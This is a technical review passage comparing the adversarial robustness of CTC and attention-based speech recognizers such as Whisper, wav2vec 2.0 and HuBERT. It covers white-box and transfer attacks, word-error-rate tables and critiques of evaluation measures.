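
There is less evidence on untargeted attacks, and almost all of it comes from Olivier and Raj's PGD curves. Das and Chau mention that the WER against the true transcript followed the same trends as the target WER, but they give no figures. A high target WER doesn't necessarily mean that a recognizer still works. The decoder-only model's 93.4% after 500 steps could come from a correct transcript or from a useless one that contains few of the attacker's words.

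Attacks cause different kinds of errors in the two outputs, which complicates any comparison of their WERs. *TransferBreaker* reports that attacks on Whisper mostly cause insertions, as the decoder repeats itself or writes fluent text unrelated to the recording, while attacks on CTC models mostly cause substitutions and deletions. CTC models can also exceed 100% WER, by breaking a word into several malformed pieces, but their errors stay close to the corrupted sound. Inserted words should raise an attention model's WER, yet Olivier and Raj measured lower WERs for the attention models under PGD. The difference in error types is therefore unlikely to have created the decoder's advantage in their test and may have made it look smaller.

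## Comparisons of large pretrained recognizers

In the 2022 experiments on shared encoders, the CTC output was easier to attack than the attention decoder. Tests of large public models often show the opposite. Under untargeted PGD, CTC recognizers built on wav2vec 2.0 usually get fewer words wrong than Whisper. But the gap depends on the dataset, and at least one large CTC model did worse than Whisper. Different organizations trained these models on different speech, so a gap between two of them is weak evidence about how the loss affects robustness.

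### Whisper at five sizes

OpenAI trained the multilingual Whisper models on 680,000 hours of transcribed speech. Olivier and Raj attacked Whisper with 200 steps of PGD on 75 LibriSpeech recordings. For comparison, they also attacked a SpeechBrain Transformer trained only on LibriSpeech. The table gives WERs for the multilingual Whisper models, and its last column gives the success rate of a targeted attack.

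| Model | Parameters | Clean | PGD, 40 dB | PGD, 35 dB | White noise, 0 dB | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 39M | 5.8% | 96.1% | 103% | 93.2% | 82.3% |
| Whisper base | 74M | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| Whisper small | 244M | 2.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% | 52.0% | 52.9% |
| Whisper medium | 769M | 1.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% | 36.5% | 64.7% |
| Whisper large | 1,550M | 1.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% | 32.6% | 82.4% |
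| SpeechBrain Transformer | 165M | 2.4% | 63.2% | 75.9% | 89.1% | 100% |

At 40 dB, PGD raises Whisper's WER to between 34% and 96%, depending on the model's size. Whisper small is about as robust to the attack as the SpeechBrain Transformer, although it was trained on about 700 times as much speech. The extra data helped against random noise. In white noise as loud as the speech, Whisper small has a WER of 52%, compared with 89% for the SpeechBrain model. Tolerance of random noise is therefore a poor predictor of robustness to adversarial noise.

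The study includes no CTC-only model, so it doesn't show which of the two architectures is more vulnerable. The answer would depend heavily on which version of Whisper was tested, because the smallest and largest differ by 62 points under the same attack.

The effect of model size is less clear in the targeted attack, which used 17 recordings, up to 2,000 steps and a loss with extra weight on the first token. The success rates are rough because a single recording changes them by about 6 percentage points. Among the multilingual models, the average SNR fell steadily from 36.6 dB for the smallest to 26.6 dB for the largest, so larger models needed louder noise. The English-only models show no such trend. The averages for Whisper medium and large conflict with the paper's rule that an attack is successful only if its SNR is above 30 dB.

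More steps might have prevented most of the failures. Pizarro and colleagues used 4,000 steps and achieved nearly perfect success against both Whisper and CTC models.

Multilingual Whisper has another weak point, a language detector that runs before transcription. Olivier and Raj used 30 steps of PGD at 45 dB to make the detector choose the wrong language. This alone raised Whisper medium's WER above 100% on Armenian and Lithuanian, two languages with little Whisper training data. The attack exploits how Whisper handles languages, so its success is not evidence about attention decoders in general.

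### Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 under the same PGD attack

Prescott and colleagues ran the 100-step PGD attack described earlier against the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, which are similar in size, using the same 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings for both. The table gives the WERs without any defence.

| ε | Whisper base (attention) | wav2vec 2.0 base (CTC) |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 5.3% | 3.9% |
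| 0.0001 | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| 0.001 | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| 0.005 | 76.8% | 17.4% |
| 0.01 | 82.1% | 23.2% |
| 0.02 | 95.5% | 34.1% |

The CTC model has a much lower WER at every perturbation level above the faintest. Uniform random noise within ε = 0.02 raised the WER of either model by only about one point, so general sensitivity to noise doesn't explain the difference.

Part of the gap probably comes from a minority of recordings for which Whisper produced far too many words. At ε = 0.001, the 95% confidence interval is ±5.2 points for Whisper and ±0.7 for wav2vec 2.0. If the WER is an average over recordings, these intervals imply a standard deviation of about 83 points across recordings for Whisper and 12 for wav2vec 2.0. If no recording had a WER above 100%, the standard deviation around a mean of 38.5% could not exceed 49 points, so some of Whisper's transcripts must contain many inserted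 words.

The attack on wav2vec 2.0 may also have been weak. At ε = 0.02, an automatic rating of speech quality fell from 4.6 to 1.6, so the noise was plainly audible, yet the model still transcribed two-thirds of the words correctly. Other PGD attacks have caused far more errors in related models with fainter noise.

### Speech Robust Bench

Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) tested many more models in *Speech Robust Bench*. They attacked each one using untargeted PGD with an L2 limit at 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB, and used the same loss the model was trained with. The table gives their measure for English, which is the increase in WER over clean speech, in percentage points, averaged over the four noise levels. HuBERT, like wav2vec 2.0, is an encoder pretrained on unlabelled speech and then trained with CTC.

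| Model | Decoder | LibriSpeech | TED-LIUM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper base | Attention | 96.7 | 80.3 | 88.5 |
| Parakeet 1.1B | CTC | – | – | 71.2 |
| Parakeet 1.1B | Transducer | – | – | 69.1 |
| Canary 1B | Attention | 61.7 | – | 61.7 |
| Whisper medium | Attention | 51.9 | 61.3 | 56.6 |
| Whisper large | Attention | 43.6 | 63.6 | 53.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | CTC | 58.0 | 24.0 | 41.0 |
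| HuBERT XL | CTC | 54.4 | 19.1 | 36.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | CTC | 44.3 | 17.9 | 31.1 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that wav2vec models are the most robust to adversarial attack and that NVIDIA's Canary and Parakeet families are highly vulnerable. They also conclude that CTC models as a group resist attacks better than attention models.

The averages combine very different results across datasets. On LibriSpeech, Whisper large and wav2vec 2.0 large are less than one point apart, and Whisper large does better than HuBERT XL and the self-trained wav2vec model. The CTC models' advantage comes from TED-LIUM, where their WER rises by 18 to 24 points, compared with 61 to 64 for the two larger Whisper models. Canary's average covers only LibriSpeech, so it excludes the dataset on which the wav2vec models did best. A fair comparison uses only the wav2vec models' LibriSpeech results, and there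 Canary is less than 4 points worse than the self-trained model.

The paper doesn't explain why wav2vec and HuBERT did so well on TED-LIUM, but the reason may be a mismatch in letter case. The public English versions of these models output capitals, which match LibriSpeech's transcripts, whereas TED-LIUM's transcripts are in lower case. If the attack computed the CTC loss on lower-case text, it was pushing the models away from letters they never output, which would do little harm. MMS, a multilingual CTC model from Meta that outputs lower case, showed no such advantage. Its WER rose by 53.1 points on TED-LIUM and 44.6 on LibriSpeech. The case mismatch is a conjecture, but repeating the attack with transcripts in capitals would settle it. The same mistake would also explain the low error rates of wav2vec 2.0 in Prescott and colleagues' test, which computed the CTC loss on normalized transcripts.

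The measure also favours models with a higher clean WER. If transcripts keep the right length, WER can rise by at most 70 points for a model that starts at 30%, but by up to 98 for one that starts at 2%. Because the results are averaged over 10 to 40 dB, they can include noise loud enough to make every word wrong in both architectures. The average then mostly reflects how many extra words each model outputs.

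The Spanish results, from a single audiobook dataset, also show no clear difference between the architectures. The WER rose by 53.8 points for MMS, 65.0 for Whisper large, 71.0 for a large wav2vec model and 84.3 for Canary. A small wav2vec model had the smallest increase, 33.8 points, but it was also the least accurate on clean speech, with a WER of 25.7%. Whisper tiny's WER rose by 269.9 points, which is possible only if it inserted many extra words.

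Shah and colleagues also computed a single noise signal meant to disrupt the transcription of any recording. On LibriSpeech, it reversed the order of the models, raising the WER by 1.7 points for Whisper medium and 3.4 for Whisper large, compared with 29.0 for wav2vec 2.0 large and 34.9 for HuBERT large.

### Parakeet with a CTC decoder and with a transducer

Parakeet is useful for this comparison because NVIDIA released it with both a CTC decoder and a transducer decoder. Like CTC, a transducer moves through the recording frame by frame, but it also uses the tokens it has already output. Shah and colleagues tested both versions at 1.1 billion parameters, and WER rose by 71.2 points with CTC and 69.1 points with the transducer.

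The two decoders differ by about 2 points, while two CTC models, Parakeet and wav2vec 2.0 large, differ by 40. On LibriSpeech alone, increases among the CTC models range from 44 to 63 points. The wav2vec family's good results therefore can't come from the CTC loss alone. Its pretraining on unlabelled speech, its encoder, or a weak attack on TED-LIUM could each explain part of them. The detailed results don't give Parakeet's figures by dataset, so it is unclear how much of the 40-point difference comes from TED-LIUM.

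Under PGD noise, which covers the whole recording, Parakeet's transducer failed about as badly as its CTC version. Transducers had looked much safer than attention models in an earlier experiment by Lu and colleagues, which used a four-second clip. Fewer than 20% of attacks on the transducer they tested produced an empty transcript, and fewer than 3% produced "thank you". But a transducer, like CTC, goes on transcribing the frames that the clip leaves untouched.

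### Four models in three languages

*TransferBreaker* (2026) describes attacks on two Whisper models and two CTC models in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, with about four hours of test speech per language. The CTC models are XLSR, a wav2vec 2.0 model with 300 million parameters, and MMS, which has 1 billion. The Whisper models have about 0.8 billion each. The attack is PGD with momentum, run for 50 steps. It halves the step size whenever the loss has not improved for ten steps, and a maximum-norm limit on the perturbation keeps the SNR at 27 dB or higher.

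The table gives the WER, followed by the CER, when the attacker has full access to the model.

| Language | Whisper medium | Whisper large-v3 turbo | wav2vec 2.0 XLSR | MMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 118.1% / 83.2% | 128.0% / 78.8% | 102.0% / 54.7% | 104.7% / 63.7% |
| Portuguese | 147.9% / 86.7% | 158.6% / 89.1% | 117.2% / 62.6% | 171.0% / 84.9% |
| Arabic | 164.2% / 85.2% | 158.4% / 79.7% | 124.9% / 67.3% | 136.4% / 66.5% |

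None of the four models is usable at this noise level. By CER, both CTC models do better than both Whisper models in every language, although in Portuguese MMS is less than 2 points ahead of Whisper medium. By WER, MMS is the worst of the four in Portuguese. XLSR, the smallest model, is the most resistant overall, so larger models weren't more robust here.

These results cast some doubt on whether wav2vec 2.0 is as robust as Prescott and colleagues' figures suggest. The models, languages and recordings differ, but XLSR transcribed almost no words correctly under an attack at 27 dB, while wav2vec 2.0 base transcribed most words correctly in much louder noise.

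The *TransferBreaker* experiments also cover models after standard adversarial fine-tuning, in which each model trains further on noise computed from its own current gradients. The main results after this training come from transferred attacks rather than white-box ones, since the researchers computed the noise on the original public model and applied it to the fine-tuned one. Under these attacks, the WER in Polish is 28.7% to 33.7% for the CTC models and 32.2% to 44.0% for the Whisper models. In Portuguese, it is 34.5% to 41.9% for CTC and 42.9% to 45.3% for Whisper, and in Arabic, 48.5% to 50.9% for CTC and 52.6% to 58.4% for Whisper. The CTC range is lower in each language, though the two overlap in Polish.

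The researchers also computed the noise directly on the fine-tuned model for two of the models and two of the languages. The table compares the WERs under the two attacks.

| Language and model | Clean | Transferred from base model | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, Whisper medium | 12.9% | 44.0% | 57.0% |
| Polish, wav2vec 2.0 XLSR | 17.3% | 33.7% | 54.1% |
| Portuguese, Whisper medium | 16.1% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
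| Portuguese, wav2vec 2.0 XLSR | 26.4% | 41.9% | 61.6% |

The white-box attack raises error rates by 13 to 20 points more than the transferred one. It also shrinks the CTC model's lead in Polish from 10 points to 3 and gives the attention model the lower error rate in Portuguese. The CTC model's error rate still rises less from its clean-speech level in both languages, by about 7 points. These white-box figures are more informative about architecture than those for the undefended models, because none of the four error rates is near or above 100%.

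### Invented text and broken words

*TransferBreaker* attributes the high WERs to loops and invented text in Whisper and to broken words in the CTC models. In the paper's example of invented text, the speaker says in Portuguese that the train arrived ten minutes late, but Whisper outputs a subtitle credit for an online community and a thank-you for watching. This output is fluent, so a reader has no sign that it is wrong.

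In the example for CTC, a three-word Polish phrase comes out as five fragments, with "zbiory" ("harvests") written as "z biory".

In these two examples, the CTC model has the higher WER even though its output is closer to the original. The Portuguese sentence has ten words and Whisper's invented one has seven, none of them correct. This makes seven substitutions and three deletions, a WER of 100%. The CTC model's Polish fragments contain three substitutions and two insertions, a WER of 167%, although only about 30% of the characters are wrong. A Polish speaker could probably guess the original phrase from them, whereas Whisper's output preserves nothing of the Portuguese sentence.

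The researchers say insertions are typical of Whisper and not of the CTC models, but they give no counts. The reported error rates allow a partial check, because any WER above 100% requires insertions. MMS must have inserted at least 71 words per 100 reference words in Portuguese, more than the minimum for Whisper in any of the three languages.

Long loops also can't be the main cause of Whisper's high averages in this test. A loop adds letters as well as words, so it should push the CER above 100% too, but Whisper's CERs are between 79% and 89%. This suggests that many of the extra words are short.

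CTC emits at most one character per encoder frame, which limits the length of its output. This prevents endless loops, but the WER can still exceed 100% because the limit is far above the length of normal speech. At 50 frames per second, ten seconds of audio could yield 250 one-letter words, about ten times as many as a person would say in that time.

### How one loop can reverse a ranking

Even a few long loops can change the result of a comparison. Suppose an attack affects ten recordings of ten words each. The CTC model gets five words wrong in every recording. The attention model gets two words wrong in nine of them but outputs "thank you" sixty times for the tenth. Those 120 words count as 10 substitutions and 110 insertions.

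| Measure | CTC model | Attention model |
|---|---|---|
| WER | 50% | 138% |
| WER, with each recording capped at 100% | 50% | 28% |
| WER of the median recording | 50% | 20% |
| Reference words transcribed correctly | 50 of 100 | 72 of 100 |

The attention model looks almost three times as vulnerable by ordinary WER, but it is the more robust of the two by every other measure in the table. The wide confidence interval for Whisper base suggests that a similar effect influenced Prescott and colleagues' comparison, though looping may not explain the whole gap.

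Capping each recording's error rate is the simplest correction, and researchers can apply it to transcripts they already have. Counting correct words also works, but it ignores invented text, which can matter more to a user than a missing word. Reporting substitutions, deletions and insertions separately would preserve that information. CER is a fairer measure of CTC's broken words, because a misplaced space counts as one wrong character instead of two wrong words, but it still counts every letter of a loop.

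Kürzinger and colleagues reported both CER and WER because a change in their ratio can indicate a change in the type of error. In their experiment with adversarial noise, the ratio stayed about the same. In the *TransferBreaker* results for Polish, the CER is 62% to 70% of the WER for Whisper and 54% to 61% for the CTC models, which would fit Whisper's errors replacing whole words. In Arabic, the ratios are nearly the same for both architectures, at 49% to 54%. The contrast between Whisper's invented text and the CTC models' broken words may therefore be weaker in some languages than in others.

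Comparing the noise needed to do the same damage to each recognizer would avoid much of this problem. Researchers could find the SNR at which each recognizer loses half of the words it transcribes correctly on clean speech. Extra words wouldn't affect the result, and no model would be compared at a noise level where it gets every word wrong.

### A pair of models with the same training data

Even with better measures, the models would still differ in how they were trained. Whisper learned only from transcribed speech, while wav2vec 2.0 and MMS first learned from unlabelled recordings. *TransferBreaker* also notes that Whisper takes log-mel features as input, while the two CTC models take the waveform. An attack has to pass through these different first stages before it reaches anything that depends on the decoder.

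OWSM-CTC and OWSM v3.1 are a more suitable pair of large models to compare. Peng, Shakeel and colleagues (2024) trained OWSM-CTC, a CTC model with 1.01 billion parameters, on 180,000 hours of public speech. OWSM v3.1, an earlier attention model with 1.02 billion parameters, was trained on the same data. Both models use the same type of encoder and have comparable accuracy on clean speech.

The two models aren't perfectly matched. The CTC model's encoder produces one vector for every 80 milliseconds of sound, while the attention model's produces one for every 40. The CTC model also feeds the CTC predictions of its middle layers into later ones, so its final output can partly account for the surrounding text. The attention model was trained with an additional CTC loss. Still, attacking these two models until the attack's loss levels off would separate the effect of the decoder from that of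 size and training data much better than comparing Whisper with wav2vec 2.0.

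## Whether noise made for one architecture harms the other

Most of the tests described so far are white-box tests, which measure how much damage an attacker can do to each recognizer, but two recognizers can reach the same error rate for unrelated reasons. In a transfer test, noise made using one model is added to audio that a different model transcribes. If noise made using a CTC model also harms an attention model, the two losses expose some of the same weaknesses.

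The linear approximation behind FGSM gives an idea of what transfer requires. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of two models' losses for the same recording. FGSM noise computed on model A changes the loss of model B by about

ε·Σ_i sign(g_A,i)·g_B,i

FGSM noise made for model A raises model B's loss at samples where the two models' gradients have the same sign and lowers it elsewhere. If the signs agree on a fraction a of the samples, and agreement doesn't depend on the size of the gradients, the net rise in B's loss is 2a − 1 times the rise from FGSM noise made for B. At a = 0.5, the noise has no systematic effect on B. At a = 0.55, it has a tenth of the full effect, which in a ten-second recording of 160,000 samples is still about 40 times the effect of random noise. Noise made for one model can therefore harm the other even if their gradients agree in sign only slightly more often than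 chance.

A successful transfer proves that the second model is vulnerable at that noise level, even if an attack using its own gradients failed. A failed transfer proves much less, because the model may still be vulnerable to other noise.

### Early tests

According to the survey *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020), most papers on attacks had not tested transfer, and those that had mostly reported failure. For another survey, *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), researchers used PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack to compute more than 17,000 adversarial examples on one DeepSpeech model. The examples failed on nine other DeepSpeech models, so transfer can fail even when both models use CTC.

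Żelasko and colleagues tested noise made for DeepSpeech 2 (CTC) on Espresso (attention), and vice versa, with a maximum norm of 0.001. The clean WER was 10.9% for DeepSpeech 2 and 4.4% for Espresso.

| Attack | DeepSpeech 2, own noise | DeepSpeech 2, Espresso's noise | Espresso, own noise | Espresso, DeepSpeech 2's noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 34.6% | 15.1% | 10.2% | 5.4% |
| PGD | 46.4% | 13.7% | 7.9% | 8.0% |

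In both directions, transferred FGSM noise raised WER about 17% as much as noise made for the model being attacked. Random noise at this level had little effect on either model, so the models seem to share a small part of their weaknesses.

PGD noise made for DeepSpeech 2 harmed Espresso as much as PGD noise made for Espresso itself. An attacker with full access to a model should find more harmful noise than one who has never seen it, so the tie is another sign that PGD was poorly optimized on Espresso, and is weaker evidence about transfer.

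Noise from the stronger targeted attack did not make the other recognizer transcribe the target sentence. Noise made for Espresso raised DeepSpeech 2's WER to 81.2%, but the target WER was 99.5%, and the researchers suggest that the noise was simply loud. Noise made for DeepSpeech 2 raised Espresso's WER to 17.9%, with a target WER of 102.3%.

### One encoder with two outputs

DeepSpeech 2 and Espresso differ in both loss and encoder, so testing noise made for one on the other can't show which difference makes the noise ineffective. Olivier and Raj tested three pairs of models that come closer to separating the effects of loss and encoder. For each pair, they computed noise on a CTC recognizer and tested it on an attention model, but only the first pair shared an encoder. The PGD noise had an SNR of 25 dB.

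| Noise from | Attention model tested | Shared encoder | WER, PGD | Target WER, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, CTC | LSTM | Yes | 121% | 85.8% |
| LSTM, CTC | Transformer | No | 34.3% | 108% |
| Transformer, CTC | LSTM | No | 14.1% | 95.8% |

A shared encoder can explain why the three results differ so much, whereas the change of loss can't, because all three tests apply noise made for CTC to attention models. CTC computes its output with one linear layer on top of the encoder, so noise that changes the CTC transcript must distort the encoder's vectors. An attention decoder on the same encoder receives those distorted vectors.

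The very high WER could also occur without a shared encoder if the LSTM CTC model produces unusually harmful noise and the LSTM attention model is unusually sensitive to any noise. One could test this with noise from a second LSTM recognizer with different weights, but Olivier and Raj had only one LSTM pair.

Another of their experiments also points to the encoder. They computed noise that pushed the output of a pretrained wav2vec 2.0 encoder away from its clean values, without using a transcript or either loss. They then tested this noise at 20 dB on both outputs of both encoders.

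| Recognizer tested | Clean WER | WER with noise | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, attention | 5.0% | 23.5% | 18.5 points |
| LSTM, CTC | 6.2% | 23.2% | 17.1 points |
| Transformer, attention | 4.1% | 8.4% | 4.3 points |
| Transformer, CTC | 5.9% | 12.9% | 7.0 points |

The results group by encoder. The increase differs by 10 to 14 points between encoders with the same output, but by only 1 to 3 points between outputs on the same encoder. There was no control with equally loud random noise, so the LSTM encoder may be less tolerant of noise in general. Even then, the outcome would depend more on the encoder than on the loss.

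Noise made to produce a chosen sentence on one model mostly failed to produce it on the other, even when the two shared an encoder. On the LSTM pair, the word error rate against the target sentence was still 85.8%. Distorting the encoder vectors is enough to make any transcript wrong, but producing a particular sentence requires each output to respond to the distortion in a particular way.

### Shared pretraining

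Recognizers can also have similar encoders because they started from the same pretrained one. Olivier and Raj tested two such wav2vec 2.0 models, one fine-tuned on 960 hours of speech and the other on 100 hours. PGD noise made on either model raised the other's WER to at least 80%. *TransferBreaker* extends this result to both architectures. Noise made on public Whisper and CTC models raised the average WER of their fine-tuned copies from 16.4% to 92.6%.

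Even targeted noise partly transferred between the two wav2vec 2.0 models, with target WERs of 48% and 61%. This transfer does not strictly require shared weights, since noise from a larger wav2vec 2.0 model that shares no weights with them gave a target WER of 63% on the 960-hour model. Noise from the 960-hour model gave a target WER of 91% on the larger one.

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) followed this up in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, where they computed noise jointly on a large wav2vec 2.0 model and a large HuBERT model. They tested 85 recordings at an average SNR of 30 dB. They measured untargeted success as the WER capped at 100%, and targeted success as 100% minus the target WER, so higher values in the last two columns mean a more successful attack.

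| Recognizer tested | Output | Self-supervised pretraining | Clean WER | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models | CTC | Yes | 1.8–7.7% | 100% | 20–81% |
| M-CTC | CTC | No | 21.7% | 76.4% | 7.5% |
| Speech2Text | Attention | No | 3.5% | 63.3% | 7.3% |
| SpeechBrain, recurrent | Attention | No | 2.9% | 86.4% | 5.9% |
| SpeechBrain Transformer | Attention | No | 2.3% | 90.6% | 6.5% |

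Noise made for CTC models caused all three attention models to get most words wrong, even though it was roughly imperceptible. A difference in training loss therefore does not reliably stop untargeted noise from transferring.

The large gap in targeted success may reflect pretraining rather than the difference between CTC and attention. The eight most vulnerable models all use CTC, but they also all had self-supervised pretraining, meaning that they first learned from unlabelled speech, and none of the attention models did. M-CTC helps separate the two factors because it uses CTC without such pretraining. Targeted success against it was 7.5%, about the same as for the attention models. It isn't a perfect control, because it learned from different speech and was much less accurate.

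In another experiment, Olivier and colleagues kept the CTC loss and the wav2vec 2.0 design and changed only the pretraining. They measured targeted success by character, a measure on which two unrelated sentences score about 15% to 20%. Attacks transferred between pretrained models fine-tuned on 960 hours scored 25% to 47%. The score was at most 11% when only one of the two models was pretrained, and 19% to 23% when neither was. A shared loss and design were therefore not enough for targeted attacks to transfer.

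Their explanation is that targeted noise transfers only between models whose internal features overlap considerably, and that self-supervised pretraining makes different models learn similar features. If they are right, two outputs that share an encoder are the extreme case of this overlap, because they receive identical features.

### From CTC models to Whisper

*Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) shows the sharpest divide between the architectures. The researchers computed untargeted noise on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, both with CTC outputs, and added it at 20 dB to three seconds of each recording. Noise computed on wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's WER from about 2% to between 5% and 19%, depending on the attack's timing. Noise computed on HuBERT raised wav2vec 2.0's WER to between 4% and 12%.

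The same kinds of noise hardly affected Whisper small. Its WER was between 4.1% and 5.3%, compared with about 4% on clean speech. In the three noisy seconds alone, the median WER was 0% for Whisper, but 12.5% to 56% for HuBERT under noise from wav2vec 2.0. Whisper small is not robust in general, though. PGD noise computed on it directly raised its WER to 61.5% at 40 dB, with a tenth of the amplitude, so the CTC noise evidently did not exploit its weaknesses.

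The researchers suggest several reasons:

- Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to override a corrupted stretch of sound.
- Whisper takes log-mel features as input and outputs subwords, while the CTC models take the waveform and output characters.
- Whisper's encoder processes a 30-second window, so it also has the clean speech on both sides of the noise.
- Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of transcribed speech, which may have made its features less sensitive to local distortions.

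They tried four kinds of noise, and all four failed on Whisper. They conclude from this that the cause is Whisper's architecture, not the design of the attack. However, Whisper small was the only attention model they tested, and it has all of these properties, so the experiment can't show which of them matters.

The SpeechBrain attention models also have decoders and output subwords, but noise made for wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT still disrupted them at 30 dB, so neither property is enough to protect a model. Access to clean speech on both sides can't fully explain the protection either, because the Transformer encoders of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT also have this access.

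Noise computed on a CTC model can harm Whisper itself when the noise is louder. In *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, Jin, Su and colleagues (2025) computed targeted noise on DeepSpeech 2 and tested it on Whisper large-v3. Three existing attacks produced WERs of 31% to 60%. When the researchers also pushed the altered recording towards the sound of a second recording, the WER rose to between 64% and 78%.

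The average SNR was only 8 to 15 dB, and the results include no clean or random-noise baseline for Whisper. Olivier and Raj's measurements are a rough substitute. They found that Whisper large had a WER of 32.6% under white noise at 0 dB, which is louder than any of the noise used here. Most of the transferred attacks raised WER above that, so loudness alone probably doesn't explain the damage. But noise that resembles a second voice may confuse a recognizer more than white noise, without exploiting any weakness specific to the recognizer's gradients.

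The strength of the original attack matters too. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, noise made for wav2vec 2.0 gave that model a WER of only 11% to 36%, while the noise Olivier and colleagues used raised the WER of both its source models to 100%. Testing that stronger noise on Whisper would show whether Whisper differs from other attention models or was only attacked with weaker noise.

### From Whisper to CTC models

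*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports substantial transfer in the opposite direction, from Whisper to CTC models. Its attack on learned speech features, optimized only on Whisper small, produced a WER of 39.8% on HuBERT and 42.1% on wav2vec 2.0, both with CTC outputs. The attack worked better within the Whisper family, with WERs of 75.4% on Whisper small itself and 53.0% on Whisper large.

The table compares this study with three of the studies that tested CTC noise on attention models.

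| Study | Noise from | Tested on | Limit or level of the noise | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olivier and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, CTC | Three attention models | 30 dB | 63–91% |
| Jin and colleagues | DeepSpeech 2, CTC | Whisper large-v3 | 8–15 dB | 31–78% |
| *Hearing the Unspoken* | wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT, CTC | Whisper small | 20 dB, for three seconds | 4–5% |
| *Beyond Waveform Robustness* | Whisper small, attention | wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, CTC | Speech-quality ratings | 40–42% |

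The two 2026 studies use nearly the same models but don't contradict each other. One tests noise from CTC models on Whisper, and the other tests noise from Whisper on CTC models. Noise can transfer better in one direction than the other, as it did between the large and base wav2vec 2.0 models. The attacks also change the audio differently, since the feature attack generates a new waveform for the whole recording instead of adding noise to part of it. Automatic ratings of speech quality limit how much that attack can change the audio, and these ratings can't be converted into an SNR.

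The two studies broadly agree where they tested similar noise. Most of the ordinary waveform attacks in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, including PGD, also transferred poorly from Whisper to the CTC models.

The feature attack may succeed partly because it alters features from WavLM. Like HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, WavLM is an encoder with self-supervised pretraining, and such encoders tend to share features. The attack may therefore work on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 because they share features with WavLM, rather than because they share a weakness with Whisper. Testing the attack on a CTC model without self-supervised pretraining would help distinguish these explanations.

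Generating a new waveform could also cause errors by itself. When the researchers removed the part of the objective that attacks the transcript, Whisper small had a WER of 6.6%, compared with 4.75% on clean speech, so this effect was small. Human listeners transcribed the altered recordings with a WER of 5.5%, so the words remained intelligible. Without the same control on the CTC models, their full increase in WER can't be attributed to transfer from Whisper.
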